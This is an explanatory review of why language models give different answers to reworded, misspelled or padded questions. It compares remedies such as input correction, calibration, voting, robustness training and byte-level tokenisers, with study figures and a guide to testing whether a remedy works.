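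Calderon and colleagues changed only the phrasing, comparing wording close to Wikipedia's with a more natural version in 104 tests across 13 models, and none of the tests showed a significant effect. This is evidence against a general penalty for fluent rewording. It doesn't rule out effects on single questions, because the tests compared overall distributions of scores, in which gains on some questions can hide losses on others. In the study by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B often answered some paraphrases of a question correctly but not others. This could be because only some wordings bring out a fact the model knows, or because some correct answers were lucky guesses.

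Hints give further evidence that models hold facts they don't produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer, which raised accuracy in all 160 combinations of model and question set. Some gain was inevitable because the hint gives away part of the answer, and the gain was smaller for longer answers. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used invented words as a control. Models often completed a real word they had failed to name when given its first piece, but English-language models given the first piece of an invented word produced that word in none of 1,600 attempts. The hint therefore works by bringing out something the model has stored, although the model may be searching for any stored word that fits both the definition and the hint.

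### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature of the input that usually appears with the right answer but doesn't determine it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on overlapping words to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model that does this would accept that "The pilot thanked the nurse" follows from "The nurse thanked the pilot", because the words are the same. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that traced BERT's answers to single tokens used as shortcuts.

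Shortcuts can explain why a synonym changes an answer. If a model links "hierarchy of needs" to Maslow without using anything else in the question, replacing the phrase removes the link, even when a reader could still work out the answer. Shortcuts can also make a model fail an unaltered question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) discusses the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", which suits the short distance but ignores the need to bring the car.

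For newer models, the best evidence from their internals concerns irrelevant details rather than single words. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems. The versions differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer or in the units used for the same quantity, and a computer algebra program confirmed that the answer stayed the same. In one problem, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second. The problem also gives the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres depending on the version.

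Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, every time, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times lower when the floor area was 80 square metres than when it was 10. For Qwen, in half of the 140 problems in the main analysis, at least one altered version cut the probability of the right answer by about 40 percent or more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 23 percent. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the correct answer, such as a torque of 6.9 newton metres in a problem whose answer was 6.928.

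Mishra and colleagues then switched off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen. The loss of confidence disappeared, while random changes of the same size at the same place had almost no effect, which shows that the heads play a part in the problem. On average, however, confidence rose above its original level by 87 percent of the loss, so the heads probably do more than pass on the irrelevant detail. The experiment covered only one model and 20 problems, chosen because the model was especially sensitive on them.

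### Which explanation fits which change

An explanation has stronger support when researchers changed something inside the model and saw the answer change than when they only found a correlation. The table separates these two kinds of evidence.

| Change to the input | Explanation that fits best | Evidence from intervention | Evidence from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing or swapped letters | The model fails to rebuild the word | Strong for correctly spelled words cut into pieces or letters, weak for typos themselves | Models recover misspelled words less often than split ones |
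| A slip that makes another real word, such as "heel" for "heal" | The tokens are normal, so only the context can reveal the mistake | None | Neurons in layers that use context are more active when a typo does no harm |
| Synonyms | Unfamiliar wording, or the loss of a word that served as a shortcut | None in the studies above | Older models relied on single words |
| Unusual sentence structure | Unfamiliar wording | None | True and false statements are harder to separate in inverted sentences |
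| Irrelevant details | The model uses details that it should ignore | Switching off four heads in one model, and Qu and Gomes's adjustment for irrelevant sentences in another | Numbers close to the answer do the most harm |
| A question asked in the other direction | The model can't retrieve a fact that it has stored | Only changes to the prompt, such as hints or answer options | Rare facts are the hardest to recall |

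The last row doesn't describe a meaning-preserving change. I included it because a test set may contain such questions by mistake, and a failure on them would then look like sensitivity to wording. The table leaves out changes to the order of answer options and to quotation marks around a prompt, because they keep the words of the question intact and none of the table's explanations obviously applies to them.

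One edit can change the answer for several reasons. A typo in a technical term breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces and may also remove the cue the model relied on. To isolate the first effect, a tester with an open model can use the control from Tsuji and colleagues, which splits the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the typo produces. If accuracy falls as much with the split word as with the typo, the split is the likely cause. If it falls only with the typo, the wrong letters matter too.

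## Reducing the loss and checking that a remedy works

Developers can try to prevent these failures before the model reads the text, while it works out an answer, during training, or in the choice of tokens. The resources required increase roughly in that order, from one extra request to retraining the whole model.

### Correcting the input

The simplest remedy is a spell-checker. In Belinkov and Bisk's test on German text containing real errors, Google's spell-checker recovered about a third of the loss in Google Translate's score. A checker that looks at each word separately misses errors that produce another real word, such as "heel" for "heal".

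A language model can use the context to correct such errors. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on task instructions, the fixed text that describes what a model should do with every item in a benchmark. They showed a model examples of damaged instructions with their corrections and asked it to repair a new one. In an iterative version, the model kept correcting its own output until nothing changed, for at most five passes.

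The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The models were Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. Two programs searched for the input changes that lowered accuracy most, one altering letters and the other replacing words. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy for each.

| Remedy | Letters altered | Words replaced | Share of average loss recovered |
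|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Correction, one pass | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Correction, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Correction by a model trained for it, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |
| Vote over several versions of the instruction | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training the model to represent damaged and clean instructions alike | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Replacing words with more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |

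Repeating the correction after the first pass helped little. Without special training, correction removed about 80 percent of the loss from altered letters but only about a quarter of the loss from replaced words, perhaps because a wrong word is hard to detect when it is spelled correctly. Replacing words with more predictable ones made performance worse, since the most predictable word may not be the one the writer meant.

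The trained corrector did best overall, but it was worse than the untrained one on altered letters. It learned from 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts, some from the same library as the test instructions, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with that library. None of the remedies noticeably changed accuracy on clean instructions.

These figures describe the worst damage a search could find on three classification tasks. The remedy also suits instructions unusually well, because the developer corrects an instruction once, can read the result, and then uses it for thousands of questions. By contrast, each user's question needs its own correction, which nobody checks.

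An unchecked corrector can do harm by replacing unusual strings with common ones. This fixes "objcets" but can corrupt a rare surname, a part number or the name of a medicine. Hydralazine treats high blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching, so swapping them produces a fluent question about the wrong drug, which is dangerous. A corrector may also rewrite dialect, such as "he be working", and so change the meaning.

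Developers can reduce this risk by preventing the corrector from changing anything that contains a digit or any term on a list of names and products, and by giving the model the original text alongside the corrected version. They should also run the corrector on several hundred clean messages, including some in the dialects their users write, and read every change it makes.

### Rewriting the prompt

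Some systems rewrite the whole prompt before the model answers. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) combines error correction with added guidance and reports gains on arithmetic, commonsense and logic problems whose text had altered letters. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a program rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions, which reduced the variance in performance on code generation by up to 40.7 percent. Such rewriting can add information that the user never gave. If the request was ambiguous, the rewriter may choose the wrong interpretation, and the model will then follow it consistently.

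A model can also paraphrase the question several times and then answer with all the versions in its context. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Same Question, Different Answers* with seven models on part of SimpleQA, where a model may decline to answer. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply for four of the models, with and without the paraphrases.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
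|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement for six of the seven models because those models gave more correct answers. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points while its wrong answers rose by 28.7. It mostly stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent. GPT-4o, the only model to give fewer correct answers, attempted fewer questions, but its accuracy on those rose from 45 to 49 percent. The experiment tested only one wording of each question, so it does not show whether different wordings now receive the same answer.

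### Choosing among fixed answers

If a task has a fixed list of answers, the software can pick the one to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of letting the model write a reply. This needs no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared the two methods on 52 tasks with prompts in many layouts. For Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy rose from 55 to 66 percent, and the variation between layouts (two standard deviations) shrank from 32 points to 3. Variation shrank for all eight open models they tested, though for some only slightly.

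Some layouts make a model favour one option whatever the question. Calibration corrects for this by measuring the average probability of each option over a batch of questions and subtracting that bias from each answer. It raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst layouts on six, with almost no extra computation.

Calibration works only if the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that 90 percent of the questions had the same answer, calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method, because it treated the model's justified preference for that answer as a bias. Calibration could easily make a spam filter worse, for example, because ordinary messages far outnumber spam.

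### Reasoning before answering

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, the three word-level edits with the most impact.

| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points. The difference is statistically significant, but the experiment covered more than 80,000 questions, enough to detect very small effects. The edits raised the error rate from 8.0 to 10.8 percent without reasoning and from 7.0 to 9.4 percent with it. Errors rose by about a third in both cases, so reasoning gave almost no protection against the relative increase. Reasoning is still worth using because it gave better scores on both clean and perturbed questions,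 but most of its benefit is unrelated to noise.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that the edits damage the reasoning itself. GPT-5 graded the written reasoning from 0 to 100, and the edits lowered the average grade by two to three points. Better grades were also associated with correct answers, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 could see the correct answer while grading. It may have marked down reasoning that led to a wrong answer, although it was told to ignore the result.

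Other studies also found that reasoning is a partial remedy at best. Faghih and colleagues found that long reasoning made six Qwen3 models more consistent across paraphrases, but many flips remained. Zhang and colleagues caused flips with irrelevant text, and more computation only partly reduced them. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, typos lowered GPT-5.4's performance more when it reasoned at length.

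### Voting

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer. This averages out the model's random variation, but it can magnify the effect of a typo. The table assumes five independent runs and a model whose wrong answers are all the same.

| Chance of a right answer, clean | Chance with a typo | Loss with one answer | Loss with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
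| 95% | 80% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 26 points |
| 80% | 40% | 40 points | 62 points |

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers to a question moves the chance of a correct result away from 50 percent. The vote corrects occasional errors if the model is still usually right after the typo, but it makes failure nearly certain if the typo has made the model usually wrong. At temperature 0, the repeated answers are almost identical, so the vote changes little.

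Voting over different wordings addresses the problem more directly, because a wording that misleads the model is only one vote among several. Faghih and colleagues tested this on 13 models, using paraphrases that GPT-4.1 mini wrote and that passed two checks of meaning. On GSM8K, the models' average accuracy over all versions of a question was 5.2 points below their accuracy on the original wording, while the accuracy of the majority vote was 1.3 points below it. Voting therefore recovered about three quarters of the loss, but it did better than the original wording for only one model.

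On SimpleQA, which is very hard for most of these models, the vote scored lower than the average version for 11 of the 13 models, as the arithmetic above predicts when a model usually gets a question wrong. For this benchmark, the study voted on the grades (correct, wrong or not attempted), so two different wrong answers counted as the same vote. A deployed system has no answer key, so it would have to compare the answers themselves, which could give better or worse results.

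Averaging the model's probabilities over several prompt layouts is a similar remedy. Seleznyov and colleagues found that it significantly narrowed the gap between layouts on four of eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could lower the average. Voting and averaging both multiply the computation needed for each answer by the number of versions.

### Training on varied input

A developer who can change the model's weights can train it on damaged or reworded text. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training with altered characters reduced the effect of character noise on the model's output from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no change. Training with altered words gave the same improvement, although altering a character disturbs the token sequence six to ten times as much as altering a word.

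Training on one kind of noise doesn't always protect a model against other kinds. Belinkov and Bisk's translation system learned to handle keyboard typos but did no better on real human errors than a system trained on clean text.

Training on varied prompt layouts has a similar limit. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that needs little computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. It raised accuracy well above that of the methods without training, but it significantly narrowed the gap between layouts on only one of eight models. The gain in accuracy came mainly from learning the tasks. When the training examples came from a different collection of data, the trained models did worse than untrained ones given two solved examples in the prompt.

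### Penalising inconsistent answers

Another approach changes the training objective so that the model loses marks for treating equivalent inputs differently. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise for this consistency directly. One method, PPCL, trains on an original and a paraphrase together and minimises

λ₁ × error on the original + λ₂ × error on the paraphrase + λ₃ × difference between the two outputs.

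The λ values set how much each part counts. The difference is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for both wordings.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared this penalty with plain training on several wordings. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain training on several wordings mostly matched or beat the penalty. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the score on the worst wording to 0.363, from 0.210 with training on one wording.

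The small models did best when each batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights, had a single prompt template. Putting every wording of an example in the same batch worked less well, because the wordings pushed 57–64 percent of the weights in opposite directions.

PPCL reduced the differences it penalised, at least for the two Llama models on tasks like those in training. On new tasks, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the strength of the penalty separately for every model, so a better setting might help. With every method, a gap of 40 to 57 percent of performance remained between the best and worst wordings. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, several methods lowered the score on the worst wording.

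*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trained models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that both versions lead to the same answer. The study's consistency score is a logarithm, converted here to the typical spread of accuracy between three wordings of a question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell from about 22 to 16 points on general knowledge and from about 26 to 20 on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 79.8 percent on general knowledge but fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent on mathematics, so the gain in consistency came partly from more consistent wrong answers.

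The benchmark may overstate Llama's gain because Choi kept only the questions on which that same model had been inconsistent. Almost any change to a model would make it look more consistent on questions chosen this way. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, which were not used to choose the questions, gained less on general knowledge, and Mistral became less consistent on mathematics.

### Finding the part of an answer that changed

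A penalty on the whole output can miss a small but serious change. If a typo in the input makes a medical summary name the wrong drug, most of the text is still the same. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore split each summary into segments at punctuation marks, match the segments from the clean and altered inputs, and penalise most heavily the pairs that differ most in meaning. They also limit the size of the added LoRA weights to keep the model close to its original state.

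The paper tests three kinds of damage to the source articles: typos combined with deleted words, synonyms, and paraphrases. It reports an average relative drop in overlap with the reference summary of 0.12 percent for BART, a small summarising model, on news articles, compared with 0.64 percent for SMART, an earlier method. But the individual drops of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.57 percent average 0.26 percent, so the reported average is correct only if some of these changes were gains that offset the losses. Without that offsetting, the improvement over SMART is about 60 percent, not the reported 81 percent.

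The results elsewhere are mixed. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, SMART had a smaller average drop than the new method. When BART was trained on news and then summarised biomedical papers, the drop from paraphrasing the input was 6.6 percent with the new method and 13.9 percent with SMART. This second comparison is better evidence because the subject was new to the model.

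When T5, another small model, was trained and tested on biomedical papers, typos and deleted words cut the overlap by 32 percent, compared with 5 percent for SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of the low overlap. That explanation is hard to accept for typos, because the summaries of clean and damaged text differed in only about 8 percent of their words.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

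Having a model read bytes instead of tokens addresses broken tokens directly. Computers store each English letter as one byte, so swapping two letters changes only two bytes and leaves the rest of the sequence intact. The model still has to combine bytes into words, but it learns to do this from every word in its training data.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest evidence, because it trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. It then tested them on altered questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The byte-level model was substantially more robust than those with standard tokenisers, and so was a model with TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead before deciding where to split the text. Reading bytes is therefore not the only way to gain robustness. None of the models handled unusual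 Unicode formatting or LaTeX mathematical notation well. The main part of the benchmark has only 40 original questions per language, which makes small differences between models hard to detect.

Splitting text into bytes is inefficient because each token covers so little text. All 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the model with Gemma-2's tokeniser. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte models as consistently behind ordinary ones in training efficiency and performance.

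Developers can also convert a finished model. In *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues reduced the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued its training for about 1,430 GPU-hours. Without extended reasoning, the new model did about as well as the original on four of seven benchmarks. On some others, such as a Chinese exam benchmark, it scored 4 to 6 points lower.

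The converted model improved at tasks that involve individual characters, and its score on one benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent. But it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and took 6.5 times as long to read a long input. The study did not test misspelled questions, so it does not show how much conversion helps with typos. No choice of tokens would help much with synonyms or unfamiliar sentence structure, because the words in those edits are already intact.

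### Testing the remedy

Testing a remedy requires measuring clean and perturbed accuracy, each with and without the remedy. The size of the loss alone is misleading because a remedy can shrink it by lowering accuracy on clean questions. The invented results below also include how often the model gives the new correct answer after an edit changes a question's meaning.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Loss | New answer correct when the meaning changes |
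|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 75% |
| Remedy A | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 74% |
| Remedy B | 72% | 70% | 2 points | 74% |
| Remedy C | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 55% |

Remedy B has a small loss but helps nobody, since accuracy is unchanged for users who make typos and lower for everyone else. Remedy C would look best without the last column, which shows that it has taught the model to give the same answer to questions that look alike, even when they mean different things. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal this because it contains only one version of each question.

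Templates are a good source of edits that change the meaning, because a program can calculate the new answer. If Sophie's total in the toy problem changes from 62 to 72, the number of bouncy balls changes from 14 to 24. Other useful edits are an added "not", a different question word or a different unit. The tester should count how often the model still gives the old answer, to distinguish a model that ignored the change from one that noticed it but made an arithmetic mistake. A correction step needs the same check, because it may replace an unusual word that the user intended.

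Training a model for this sensitivity does not guarantee it. CoIN, the third method that Sadrieh and Štefánik compared, trains a model to represent equivalent prompts alike and to separate prompts that look similar but differ in meaning. When each prompt came with its correct answer, as in training, CoIN's separation was at least 0.74, and no other method exceeded 0.063. When separation was measured at the end of the prompt without the answer, as it would be for a user's question, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models CoIN did worse than the best plain training.

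Each remedy should also be tested on edits that weren't used to build it. Tests of a model trained on keyboard typos should include real human errors and missing spaces. A model trained on one language model's paraphrases should be tested on another model's or, better, people's. Choi's training and test questions both contain paraphrases by the same two models, so the results can't show whether the gain extends to ordinary users' wording.

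Showing that a remedy reduces a loss also takes more questions than showing that the loss exists, because the tester is comparing two uncertain losses. If the flips with and without the remedy are unrelated, it takes twice as many. With 10 percent of results flipping, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,000 questions, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 3,900. Using the same questions and edits for both versions of the system usually reduces that number, because many of the flips will then be the same.
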